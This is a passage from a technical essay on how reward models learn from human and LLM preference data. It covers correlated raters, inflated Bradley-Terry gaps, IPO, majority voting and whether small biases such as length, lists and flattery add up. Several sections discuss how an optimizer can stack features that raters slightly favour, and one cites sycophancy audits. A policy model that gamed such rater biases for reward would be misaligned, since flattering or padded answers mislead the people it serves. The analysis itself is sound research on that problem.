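Hiring more people into the same clusters barely helps. As a cluster grows, its effective size approaches 1/ρ, which is 10 in this example, so five clusters can never be equivalent to more than 50 independent raters. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports an extreme case with repeated ratings by the same language model. Ten ratings were equivalent to between one and two independent ones. For the model with the most correlated ratings, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number from 1.116 to 1.123.

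Correlation can also create a shift in a particular dataset. When choice probabilities average near 50%, a ρ of 0.1 means that they have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points across clusters (√(0.1 × 0.25)). The average of five clusters then typically differs by about 7 points from the average of all the clusters the developer could have recruited. A reward model trained on those five learns this accidental leaning as it would any other preference. Recruiting from more vendors averages out leanings that differ between vendors, but not a bias they all share.

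Replacing people with language models does not solve the problem, because the models' errors are also correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often ten model judges erred on the same preference pairs. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger judges from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges when classifying how two sentences relate. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on comparable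 tasks.

### Why agreement checks miss a shared bias

Developers often check label quality by giving the same pairs to several raters and counting how often they agree. If two raters independently choose A with probability p, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)².

A shift in preference from 50% to 53% raises agreement between raters only from 50% to 50.18%. Most pairs are less evenly matched. If raters pick the better response 84% of the time, they agree on 73.1% of comparisons. A bias of 0.12 in log-odds that helps the better response in half of the pairs and the worse one in the other half changes average agreement by less than a tenth of a point, while randomly flipping 10% of the labels would lower it to 64.8%. Agreement checks are therefore good at finding careless raters but nearly useless for detecting a small bias that raters share. A strong shared bias can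 even raise agreement, since raters who all follow the same rule of thumb agree more often than raters who weigh the content.

Even a unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than it would be if the judges' errors were independent. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong according to the majority of 100 human annotators. With independent errors, the figure would have been about 0.02%. The human majority is an imperfect standard on ambiguous items, but this is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

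A low measured correlation between judges can also be falsely reassuring. Hossain and colleagues kept the votes of their ten judges fixed and reversed the reference labels on selected pairs, to imitate cases where the order of the responses had swayed judges and led the panel to the wrong answer. As the reversed share rose to 20%, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the apparent number of independent judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but the accuracy of verdicts supported by at least three quarters of the judges fell to 79%. The researchers constructed this case, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

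Asking raters to explain their choices may not reveal the bias either. Wu had 50 people compare chatbot responses and then, in 200 trials, showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. The raters noticed the swap in only 9% of trials, and some justified the substituted response with details found only in that response. The experiment did not test for a consistent bias, but it suggests that raters' explanations are poor evidence of what determined their choices.

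## When does training read a slight but reliable preference as a strong one?

A Bradley-Terry reward gap measures how reliably raters choose one response over another, not how much better it is. Raters may barely care about a feature and still produce a large gap if it decides their choice almost every time.

### Reliability and strength

In the random-utility model, the learned gap is the perceived difference between A and B divided by the scale of the raters' errors, so halving the errors doubles the gap. If the difference is 0.12 and the error scale is 1, raters choose A 53% of the time. If the error scale falls to 0.02, they choose A 99.8% of the time and the gap grows to 6, although they value A no more than before. Sun and colleagues note that the learned scores absorb the error scale, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether the perceived difference or the error scale changed.

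The size of the errors varies from pair to pair. A rater can easily misjudge either of two answers to a medical question when they take different approaches. But if both answers have the same text, one formatted as a paragraph and the other as a bulleted list, any misjudgment of the content applies to both and cancels out. Only the formatting differs, so even raters who slightly prefer lists will pick the list nearly every time.

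Slight preferences that raters act on consistently seem to be common. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had annotators rate two responses separately on a five-point scale and then choose between them. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, the annotators still consistently preferred one response. Some of these preferences may reflect differences in quality that a five-point scale is too coarse to record.

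An extreme case is a rater who judges content first and uses formatting only to break ties. Suppose 6% of pairs tie on content, and the rater always chooses the list in those pairs and half the time in the rest. The list then wins 53% of all pairs, a three-point shift from even. But in the tied pairs the probability of choosing the list is 1, so the log-odds are infinite.

### What sets the gap when one side always wins

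When one response wins every comparison with another, the average loss is ln(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the reward gap between them. This loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. Logistic regression has the same problem when data are separable, meaning that some weighted sum of the features predicts every outcome correctly. The size of the learned gap then depends on how the developer trains the model.

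One influence is how long training runs. Take a model with a single weight w on the feature, so that w is also the gap. Each step raises w by the learning rate times 1/(1 + e^w), the probability that the model still gives to the wrong outcome. Starting from zero and treating the steps as very small, w satisfies

w + e^w = 1 + T,

where T is the learning rate times the number of steps. The gap is 2.2 when T is 10, 4.6 when T is 100 and 6.9 when T is 1,000. Ten times as much training adds about 2.3, and a developer who stops early gets a smaller gap.

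Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, keeps the gap finite. If the developer adds αw²/2 to the average loss, w stops growing when 1/(1 + e^w) = αw. An α of 0.01 gives a gap of 3.4, and an α of 0.001 gives 5.2. An α of 0.01 hardly affects an ordinary three-point shift, whose gap falls from 0.120 to 0.115. With weight decay, the gap also depends on how often the feature differs within a pair. If it differs in only 1% of pairs, the upward push on w is a hundredth as strong, so the gap is the same as if the feature differed in every pair and α were a hundred times larger.

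A model's capacity determines whether it can separate the cases where the list always wins from the rest. In the earlier example, the rater breaks ties by formatting, and ties make up 6% of pairs. Suppose quality favors one side or the other by 2 units in the remaining 94%. A model that can't recognize ties has to give lists the same weight in every pair. The best weight is about 0.27, because a larger one would make its predictions worse for the pairs decided by quality. A model that recognizes ties can learn a huge gap for lists in tied pairs and no gap in the others.

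With even more capacity, a network could memorize individual pairs. Most pairs have only one label, so each looks like a unanimous preference, and a memorizing network would widen the gap for every pair, including those labeled by a misclick. Wang and colleagues report that their best reward model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on a benchmark. Scores for different prompts are not comparable, so this range doesn't mean that any one pair had a gap that large. But even a gap of 10 implies that the higher-scored response loses only about one in 22,000 comparisons, and a handful of annotators per pair can't justify nearly that much certainty.

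### Putting a limit on the gap

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the reward gap between two responses is infinite, the KL penalty that should keep the policy near the reference policy has no effect on that pair. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength λ multiplies the reference policy's odds of writing A instead of B by e^(gap/λ). If the gap is infinite, the policy never writes B, however large λ is.

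According to the paper, having only a few labels can create the same problem even when raters as a whole aren't unanimous. If raters choose A 80% of the time, all three raters in a group of three will choose it about half the time. The paper traces the problem to the log-odds scale, on which raising a win rate from 96% to 99% is as large a change as raising it from 50% to about 80%.

Identity preference optimization (IPO) makes the penalty for moving away from the reference policy effective again by rewarding the win probability instead of its log-odds. Suppose A and B are the only two responses and the reference policy writes them equally often. If raters choose A with probability p, the policy trained with IPO writes A with probability σ((p − 1/2)/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. When A always wins, the policy writes it 62% of the time if λ is 1 and 99.3% of the time if λ is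 0.1.

In practice, IPO trains on recorded choices. For each pair, it takes the log-odds of writing the chosen response rather than the rejected one, subtracts the reference policy's log-odds, and pushes the difference toward 1/(2λ). This target is finite even if one response always wins. If A wins 53 of 100 comparisons, 53 of them push A's difference toward 1/(2λ) and 47 push it toward −1/(2λ). The average is 0.03/λ, which matches the formula.

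Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with three possible responses and one recorded preference for each pair, all consistent with a single ranking. Direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model, ended up producing only the top response, however strong the penalty. IPO stayed near the reference policy when the penalty was strong. They suggest that ordinary RLHF is less vulnerable because reward models underfit their data and developers regularize them. An infinite gap is therefore mostly a danger for methods without a separate reward model, and the toy problem can't show how serious it is for a large language model.

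IPO limits the reward gap, but it doesn't measure how strongly raters prefer a response, only how often they choose it. A response that always wins gets a push about 17 times as large as one that wins 53% of the time (0.5 against 0.03). Raters who always break ties in favor of lists therefore produce the same push as raters who always reject dangerous advice.

Later work has extended the method and questioned how much the exact gap matters. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, reports that an online version of IPO is equivalent to Nash-MD, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in pairwise comparisons. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, so many different score scales would work. This is true when responses differ in only one respect, but when one has better content and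 the other has better formatting, the ranking depends on the size of both gaps.

### Majority-vote labels

Developers can make a preference look more reliable before training begins by collecting several votes on each pair and keeping only the majority's choice. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), this is standard practice when a pair has several annotators. If m independent raters each choose A with probability p, and m is odd, the majority chooses A with probability

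P_m = the sum, over k from (m + 1)/2 to m, of C(m, k) p^k (1 − p)^(m − k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to pick k raters out of m. The table shows what happens to a three-point bias and to a quality difference that 70% of raters recognize.

| Raters per pair | Majority when p is 53% | Reward gap | Majority when p is 70% | Reward gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 53% | 0.12 | 70% | 0.85 |
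| 3 | 54% | 0.18 | 78% | 1.29 |
| 5 | 56% | 0.23 | 84% | 1.64 |
| 101 | 73% | 0.98 | over 99.9% | 11 |
| 1,001 | 97% | 3.5 | over 99.9% | 91 |

If the developer trains on all the votes instead, the gaps stay at 0.12 and 0.85 however many raters there are.

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, prove a general version of this result for logistic regression with normally distributed features. Training on majority labels inflates the learned weights by a factor that grows like √m, while training on every vote recovers the correct scale. For a preference close to 50%, the factor is about 0.8√m. In tests on two real datasets and one partly synthetic one, models trained on majority labels were less accurate and less well calibrated than models trained on every vote.

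Cheng and colleagues also find that when the assumed model of how people label is wrong, extra votes improve the direction of the estimated weights if the developer aggregates them by majority vote, but barely improve it otherwise. Their theory assumes that all labelers follow the same underlying rule, and any bias they share would be part of that rule.

With up to five raters, majority voting inflates the bias and the quality difference almost equally, so the bias stays at about 14% of the quality difference. With 101 raters, it is only 9%. The growth of all the rewards is therefore a greater danger than bias overtaking quality. Because the KL penalty stays the same, larger rewards move the policy further in every direction the raters favor, including the biased one.

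Real projects are near the top of the table. Wang and colleagues asked for three to five annotators per pair, which would multiply a small gap by between 1.5 and 1.9. Correlated preferences among raters would limit the effect further. If all of a pair's raters came from one cluster with a correlation of 0.1, even a majority vote of a thousand raters would favor A only about 58% of the time, because it would mostly reflect which way that cluster happened to lean.

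Filtering can inflate gaps more than voting does. If a developer keeps only pairs on which three raters agree unanimously, A's odds of being the recorded winner become p³ to (1 − p)³. This triples the log-odds, so a three-point bias produces a gap of 0.36 in the remaining data. Wang and colleagues used a milder filter. They averaged the three most similar annotations of each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these differed widely, and then dropped the 22% whose average rounded to zero. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. The filter probably removed many careless labels, but it also removed evidence that people disagreed.

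A neural reward model may learn a large gap from a slight preference even when it trains on every annotator's vote. *Diverging Preferences* found that reward models trained on all the annotators' labels still gave disputed pairs gaps similar to those for pairs with high agreement. Each pair has so few votes that the model has to predict disagreement from the text, and this result suggests that it does so poorly.

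### Small errors near certainty

When raters prefer one answer nearly 100% of the time, the data also barely constrain the size of the reward gap. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study how this affects comparisons missing from the training data. Suppose raters choose a mediocre answer with attractive formatting over a plain version of the same answer 99% of the time, and choose a plain answer with better content over that plain mediocre one 98% of the time. Nobody has compared the formatted answer with the better one.

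Since reward gaps add along a chain, the Bradley-Terry model has to predict this comparison from the other two. The formatted answer leads the mediocre one by 4.60 and the better answer leads it by 3.89, so the formatted answer should beat the better one by 0.70, or 67% of the time. An error of one percent of the first probability's value, too small for most developers to notice, can change that prediction substantially. The prediction falls to 50% if the first probability is 98.01% and rises to 99.5% if it is 99.99%. The paper uses the same numbers without this example and reports 96% for the second case, but its own formula gives 99.5%.

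Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this sensitivity can be arbitrarily large as preferences approach certainty, but high sensitivity is confined to a small part of the range. By their formula, if the two known probabilities were equally likely to take any value, the predicted probability would change more than twice as fast as one of them in about 7% of cases and more than ten times as fast in 0.3%. When one known preference is an even split, a one-point error in the other moves the prediction by one point. The problem therefore concerns features that nearly always win, rather than biases that tip 3% of choices.

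To test whether a trained language model also behaves this way, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimization on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second 99% of the time in every dataset, while the rate at which the second beat the third varied across datasets from 0% to 100% in five-point steps. No examples compared the first with the third. After comparatively small changes in the data, the model shifted from almost never choosing the first animal over the third to almost always choosing it. Some of these shifts occurred where the theory did not predict them, which the researchers tentatively attribute to the model's existing biases and to difficulties in optimization.

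They suggest weakening the near-certain preferences or using rankings of three or more responses, which are less sensitive but cost more to collect.

### Pairs that look very different

The reward gaps for two equally reliable preferences can also grow at different speeds during training. A reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers, called its representation, and computes the score as a weighted sum of them. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) show in *When Distance Distracts* that the size of a training update depends on how wrong the prediction was and how far apart the two responses' representations are. For the final layer this is exact. If e is the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, D is the distance between the representations and η is the learning rate, one update changes the weights by ηeD and the reward gap by ηeD². For the same error, doubling the distance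 quadruples the change in the gap.

When the data have a finite best fit, the distance between the two responses' representations mainly affects how soon training reaches that fit. A 53% preference still ends at a reward gap of 0.12. If one kind of response always wins, the gap has no finite endpoint, and when training stops it will be larger for a feature that changes the representation a lot than for one that changes it little.

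The effect appeared on RewardBench, a standard set of pairs for testing whether reward models pick the better response. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, updates were larger when the two responses were farther apart. Responses were closest together in the reasoning pairs, probably because a correct solution and one with a single decisive mistake look much alike, and these pairs produced the weakest updates.

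Xie and colleagues then divided each pair's loss by the pair's distance, relative to a running average. They trained two small models on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each. Average accuracy rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points and accuracy on reasoning by 3.3 to 7.6 points, although one model lost 2.2 points on chat. When choosing from up to 402 candidates, the adjusted reward models also picked responses that a larger reward model scored higher.

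This is good evidence that ordinary training neglects subtle differences. It is weaker evidence about bias, since the experiments did not measure preferences for length or formatting. The adjustment would not necessarily reduce such preferences, because two responses that differ only in a trivial detail may also have similar representations. The adjustment would then give more weight to the rater's tie-breaking habit.

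### Recording how strongly raters prefer

A more direct approach is to ask raters how much better the chosen response is, which Anthropic's researchers did before discarding most of the answers. Wang and colleagues used these answers in training. Their annotators called the chosen response slightly better, better or much better, which the researchers coded as m = 1, 2 or 3. They then multiplied the loss by this number:

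loss = −m ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

A choice with strength 3 counts as much as three choices with strength 1. For otherwise identical pairs, the fitted gap is the logarithm of A's total strength divided by B's. Suppose A wins 53 comparisons with strength 1 and B wins 47 with strength 2. The totals are 53 and 94, so weighting by strength changes the gap from 0.12 in A's favor to 0.57 in B's. If all the choices are equally strong, the gap stays at 0.12.

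Weighting by strength should help with biases that mainly affect close comparisons. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators chose the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, or about 53 to 47 among tasks where they stated a preference. The gap was larger among slight preferences (18.5% against 14.8%) than among stronger ones (23.1% against 21.7%). Weighting would therefore shrink the log-odds in favor of the second response from 0.13 to about 0.1. Wang and colleagues can't tell whether annotators favored the second position or whether stronger models had written more of the second responses.

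An older method puts the strength inside the loss, as a margin by which the chosen response should lead:

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m).

The margin m also exaggerates a small bias. If raters split 53 to 47, the best-fitting reward gap is 0.12 without a margin, 0.22 if every choice has strength 1 (m = 1), and 1.08 if every choice has strength 3 (m = 3). Each choice pushes the chosen response's reward to lead by at least m. When raters disagree, these pushes oppose each other, and the gap in favor of the slight majority's choice grows with m.

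In tests, the weighted loss improved accuracy modestly and inconsistently. With a 70-billion-parameter model and 6,766 training pairs, Wang and colleagues reached 92.7% on RewardBench with the weighted loss and 91.5% with both the ordinary and margin losses. When they started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, the weighted loss scored 93.7%, the ordinary loss 92.7% and the margin loss 93.0%. Xie and colleagues tested the weighted and margin losses on their smaller models. The weighted loss raised average accuracy by 0.3 points on one model and lowered it by 0.4 on the other, while the margin loss lowered it by about a point on both. They suggest that noisy strength labels may be the cause. RewardBench checks only which response scores higher, so these results don't show whether the reward gaps became more proportionate.

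Even with a weighted loss, the reward gap grows without limit for a feature that always wins. If raters choose the list in every tie, all the weight favors the list, even if they mark it as only slightly better each time. The low weight slows the gap's growth but doesn't stop it.

A model trained to predict the ratings themselves doesn't read a slight but reliable preference as a strong one. If raters consistently give lists 3.1 out of 4 and paragraphs 3.0, the model learns a gap of 0.1, no matter how reliable the difference is. Wang and colleagues' model of this kind scored 93.0% on RewardBench, about as well as the one they trained with a weighted loss. But ratings bring back the difficulty of getting people to use a scale in the same way, and raters who sincerely think a well-formatted answer is much better will rate it much higher on any scale.

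## Do separate biases add up?

A response can have several features that raters slightly favor. It may be longer than the alternative, contain a bulleted list, open with a compliment and agree with the user. In the Bradley-Terry model, the rewards for these features add up if each feature's effect on raters doesn't depend on what else the response contains. If twenty features each raise a response's chance of being preferred from 50% to 53%, a response with all twenty would be preferred 92% of the time over an otherwise equal response with none.

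### Adding rewards and multiplying odds

Take the weighted-sum reward again, but separate quality, q, from the yes-or-no features that the developer does not want rewarded:

r = q + w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + … + w_k f_k.

A. Springall proposed a model of this form in 1973. In it, the logarithm of an item's worth is a linear function of the item's measured properties (*Bradley-Terry model*, Encyclopedia of Mathematics). *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) describes a study that used such properties, including roughness and sharpness, to explain which sounds people find unpleasant.

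If A and B are equally good, and A has all k features while B has none, the reward gap is w_1 + w_2 + … + w_k. The odds of choosing A are e raised to the reward gap, so each feature multiplies the odds by its own factor. A three-point bias multiplies the odds by 53/47, or 1.13, and two such biases multiply them by 1.27.

| Biases | Reward gap | Odds multiplied by | Raters choose A | Adding percentage points |
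| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.12 | 1.13 | 53% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.60 | 1.82 | 65% | 65% |
| 10 | 1.20 | 3.32 | 77% | 80% |
| 20 | 2.40 | 11 | 92% | 110% |

Adding percentage points works for a few biases because the log-odds curve is nearly straight around 50%, but with twenty biases it gives an impossible answer.

Several small biases can also outweigh a clear difference in quality. If 70% of raters recognize that B is better, B leads A by 0.85 in reward. One bias in A's favor lowers B's share to 67%. Eight such biases add up to 0.96, and raters then choose A, the worse response, 53% of the time.

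### Ordinary pairs show little of the total

Two responses in a training dataset seldom differ in every feature at once. Take 25 features, each worth 0.12, that appear independently of one another in half of all responses. For any one feature, two random responses match half of the time, only A has it a quarter of the time, and only B has it a quarter of the time. The difference f_A − f_B therefore has a variance of 1/2. The variances of independent contributions add, so the reward gap from all 25 features has a standard deviation of

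0.12 × √(25/2) = 0.42.

The gap is this small because A and B each have features the other lacks. It is well below the gap of 1.1 to 1.6 estimated from rater agreement for typical pairs. But a response with all 25 features scores 25 × 0.12, or 3.0, higher than one with none, and raters would choose it 95% of the time.

With k features of weight w, the typical difference is w√(k/2), which grows with the square root of the number of features. The largest difference available to an optimizer is wk, which grows in proportion to the number of features. For 100 features of weight 0.12, the typical difference is 0.85 and the largest is 12.

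Hardly any training pairs come close to the largest possible difference. About 96% of responses have between 8 and 17 of the 25 features, and only one in 34 million has all of them. Among 100,000 random pairs, the biases would probably never add up to more than 2. The reward model can still estimate the weights well. With 10,000 otherwise evenly matched pairs, the standard error is about 0.03 for each weight and 0.14 for their sum.

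But the figure of 3.0 is an extrapolation far beyond the pairs that raters judged. If raters ignored any features beyond the seventeenth and treated a response with fewer than eight as if it had eight, their choices in ordinary pairs would look almost the same, but a response with all the features would beat one with none by only 1.08.

### Independent features, independent raters and additive effects

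The phrase "independent biases" can refer to three different conditions, and each affects a different number in this example.

The typical difference of 0.42 depends on features being independent across responses. For instance, responses with lists must have the same average length as responses without them. If any two features had a correlation of 0.1, the typical difference in an ordinary pair would be 0.78, a larger share of the total, which would still be 3.0.

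Raters are independent if knowing the error in one recorded choice doesn't help predict the error in another. Cattelan considers independence unrealistic when the same person judges many pairs. Correlated errors make the standard error of the sum larger than 0.14, but they don't change the expected sum.

The stacking argument depends on effects being additive, meaning that a feature changes the log-odds by the same amount whatever other features the response has. Even if features are statistically independent across responses, their effects on raters' judgments may not add up. For example, raters might stop caring about formatting once a response looks polished.

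### Features that occur together

Longer responses tend to have more lists, so a simple win rate for either feature includes part of the other's effect. Suppose length and lists are each worth 0.12, and the differences between responses in the two features have a correlation of 0.5. Measured alone, each feature seems to be worth about 0.18 (0.12 + 0.5 × 0.12). Adding the two estimates gives 0.36 instead of the true 0.24.

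Fitting both features in one regression avoids this double counting. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, an analysis of Chatbot Arena votes, the coefficient on lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression also included length. *PRISM-X* (2026) also found a smaller effect of sycophancy on people's preferences after accounting for length.

In a joint regression, a correlation of ρ between two features multiplies the standard error of each weight by 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 2.3 when ρ is 0.9. An overestimate of one weight tends to come with an underestimate of the other, so their sum remains precise. A developer may therefore know how much reward long responses with lists receive without knowing how much is due to the length and how much to the lists. This becomes a problem when the policy starts to write long responses without lists, or short responses with them.

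When two features always appear together, no amount of data can separate their effects. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) gives a general condition for separating feature effects in a model that also includes a score for each item. The data determine all the weights if no feature difference is an exact combination of the other feature differences and the item scores.

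*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) compares win rates with regression weights for language models choosing between items such as names or numbers, and reports that both can understate a feature's effect. Other preferences add noise to the win rate, and the regression may assign some of the feature's weight to a correlated feature that predicts choices better.

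Prompts that reverse the usual correlation between two features help separate them. *The Granularity Gap*, a 2026 audit of sycophancy in Gemini models, found that longer responses generally received higher sycophancy scores (rank correlation 0.18 across 1,200 responses). In one category of prompts, the correlation was −0.16 because the most sycophantic responses were short and effusive. On those prompts, raters who favored length would choose differently from raters who favored flattery.

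Regression also can't separate a feature from a quality the developer hasn't measured. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that people perceived longer responses as more factual and informative. Some of that perception may be correct, in which case part of the weight on length is not a bias.

### When one feature changes the effect of another

The effects of separate features on people's choices do not always add up. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) describes a coffee taste test that used all eight combinations of two brew strengths, two roast colors and two brands. Consumers made 26 judgments on each of the 28 possible pairs. In an additive model, brand changes the log-odds by only 0.02. When the model allows interactions between pairs of factors, one brand leads by about 0.40 at one brew strength and trails by about 0.37 at the other.

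If the effects were additive, a departure as large as the one Bradley found would occur in about 0.15% of such experiments. An additive analysis would have shown almost no effect of brand, although at either strength the effect of brand was more than three times as large as a three-point bias. Early researchers had difficulty computing such results. *A ranking experiment with paired comparisons and a factorial design*, a Virginia Tech thesis, solved the case of two factors with two levels each but found the equations for larger designs mostly impractical. Bradley and El-Helbawy published a general method in 1976.

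A preference for agreement probably depends on context too. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) analyzed three preference datasets and found that the chosen responses were slightly more validating on average. The direction and size of this effect depended on whether the user's claim was valid, how open the user was, the topic, and how raters gave their judgments. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate, so a single weight on agreement would describe these choices poorly.

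Chen and colleagues tested the additive model more directly on AI responses. They took responses from 21 language models, rated by 1,396 people, and measured twelve features of each, including length, formatting and refusal language. Responses that were one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. This effect was 1.4 points larger for each standard deviation increase in prompt length, and 1.7 points larger in conversations about controversial topics.

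Even so, allowing for interactions and curved effects barely improved predictions. An additive logistic model ordered about 66% of pairs correctly, and a flexible model with the same inputs did only 0.76 percentage points better. The additive model is therefore a reasonable approximation for ordinary pairs. This is weaker evidence about the size of the gaps, which accuracy doesn't measure, and about extreme combinations, which were rare in these responses from late 2023.

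*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) attributes the benefit of combining weak features to nonlinear and context-dependent interactions. Sentiment and politeness each had almost no correlation with preference, yet combining such features with a language model improved its predictions. But weak features can be useful together without any interaction. In the additive model, if each of ten features alone would make a response preferred 53% of the time, a response favored by all ten is preferred 77% of the time.

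### How much does another cue add?

The effect of each cue on its own doesn't determine their combined effect. Suppose there are ten cues, such as a list or a friendly opening, and a response with any one of them beats a plain response 53% of the time. The following populations of raters all fit that description:

- Each cue sways every rater slightly, and the effects add. A response with all ten cues wins 77% of the time.
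- Six raters in a hundred always choose a response with at least one cue over a plain one, and the rest are indifferent. Ten cues then have the same effect as one, and the response wins 53% of the time.
- Each cue has its own group of six raters in a hundred who always follow it, and the remaining 40 raters are indifferent. The response wins 80% of the time, so in this case the percentage points do add.

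Statisticians can represent such groups with a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, but *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes these mixtures as very hard to analyze.

Saturation can also occur within a single feature. An extra hundred words changes a short answer more than it changes an essay. LMSYS therefore divides the difference in length by the combined length, then rescales the result. Before rescaling, answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Chen and colleagues use the logarithm of the word count, so each doubling of length adds the same reward, and an optimizer has to add more and more words for the same gain. Cattelan describes models that estimate such curves from the data instead, but notes that they may need large datasets.

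The log-odds of preferring a response with several cues can be less than the sum of the log-odds for each cue alone, even when the cues' perceived values add up exactly. If a response with ten cues looks so unlike the plain version that the scale of raters' errors rises from 1 to 1.5, the reward gap is 0.80 instead of 1.20. Cues may also compete during reward-model training. When Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, added preferences for bold text and lists to training data in equal proportions, the preference for bold text tended to dominate.

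### Biases in opposite directions

Raters may like some features and dislike others. If 13 of the 25 features in the example are worth 0.12 each and the other 12 are worth −0.12 each, a response with all 25 leads one with none by only 0.12. But a response with just the 13 favored features still leads one with just the 12 disliked features by 3.0, and two random responses still typically differ by 0.42. An optimizer can keep the features raters like and drop the ones they dislike, so opposing biases limit the total only when the features are hard to separate, for instance when extra detail inevitably makes an answer slower to read.

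Opposing preferences among raters cancel more completely. Bradley gives an example in which two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three diets. One judge chose the first diet in 1 of 10 comparisons and the other chose it in 7 of 10. The pooled data showed no clear difference between the diets, which won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, although the judges disagreed more than chance would easily explain. Reward models also learn from pooled choices. If half of the raters favor lists by 0.12 and the other half dislike them by the same amount, an otherwise even pair stays at 50% and an optimizer gains no reward by adding lists.

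### Comparisons that would test additivity

Edited versions of the same response test additivity better than natural pairs, in which features occur together and rarely accumulate. A developer could write four versions of an answer: one with a list, one with a friendly opening, one with both, and one with neither. If the effects are additive, adding the list changes the log-odds of the answer being preferred by the same amount whether or not it has a friendly opening.

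With n choices for each of these two comparisons, the difference between the two estimated effects has a standard error of about 2√2/√n. Suppose the list has an effect of 0.12 without the friendly opening and no effect with it. For that difference to equal two standard errors, each comparison would need about 2,200 choices, or 4,400 in total.

Testing many cues together takes far fewer comparisons. If a developer already knows that each of ten cues wins 53% of the time alone, raters can compare a response that has all ten with a plain version. The response with all ten should win 77% of the time if the effects add, and 53% if they saturate completely. With 200 comparisons, the standard error is only about three points. This test measures the combined effect, which is what matters for optimization, but it can't identify which cues interact.

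Researchers in marketing and other fields already run experiments that separate the effects of features. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) describes conjoint analysis, in which people choose repeatedly between options whose attributes vary independently by design. To also estimate interactions, the experiment must include enough combinations of attributes, as the coffee test did. LMSYS described its analysis as observational and planned randomized trials of length and formatting.

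A design with three features and eight versions of a response has 28 possible pairs, enough for two tests. Bradley's methods can check first whether any set of eight scores fits the choices, and then whether those scores are sums of three feature weights. If no set of scores fits, the choices may contain preference loops, which Cattelan notes can arise when people attend to different features in different pairs.

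## What biases of this size have been measured in human comparisons?

Several studies have estimated how much individual features of a response affect people's choices. When two responses are otherwise evenly matched, the effects range from less than one percentage point to more than twenty, so a three-point shift is ordinary. Almost all of these estimates are correlational, though, and part of each may reflect real differences in quality.

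### Length and formatting

In August 2024, LMSYS added style features to the Bradley-Terry regression behind the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. The regression has one coefficient for each chatbot and one for each style feature. The length coefficient therefore measures the advantage of longer responses after accounting for the overall strength of the two chatbots. Without the chatbot coefficients, it would also reflect any tendency of stronger chatbots to write more.

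| Feature | Coefficient with all four features | Win rate with a lead of one standard deviation | Coefficient without length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 0.249 | 56.2% | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 50.8% | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 50.6% | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 50.5% | 0.056 |

LMSYS normalized the differences between responses before fitting, but its post doesn't define the normalization. The win rates in the table are based on the assumption that LMSYS divided the differences by their standard deviation, a common way to make coefficients comparable. If so, a typical lead in length has about twice the effect of the three-point bias, and a typical lead in lists has about a quarter of it. A response that leads by one standard deviation in all four features gains 0.32 and wins 58% of otherwise even comparisons.

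Headers, bold text and lists lose much of their apparent effect when the regression includes length. Their coefficients add up to 0.21 without length and 0.07 with it. Adding formatting to the regression lowers the length coefficient only from 0.267 to 0.249.

These adjustments moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th on the leaderboard, Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. But ranks are a poor measure of the size of a style effect, because many chatbots have nearly equal scores. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing as little as 0.02% of the votes can change which model comes first. They removed the most influential votes, so removing the same number at random would affect the rankings much less.

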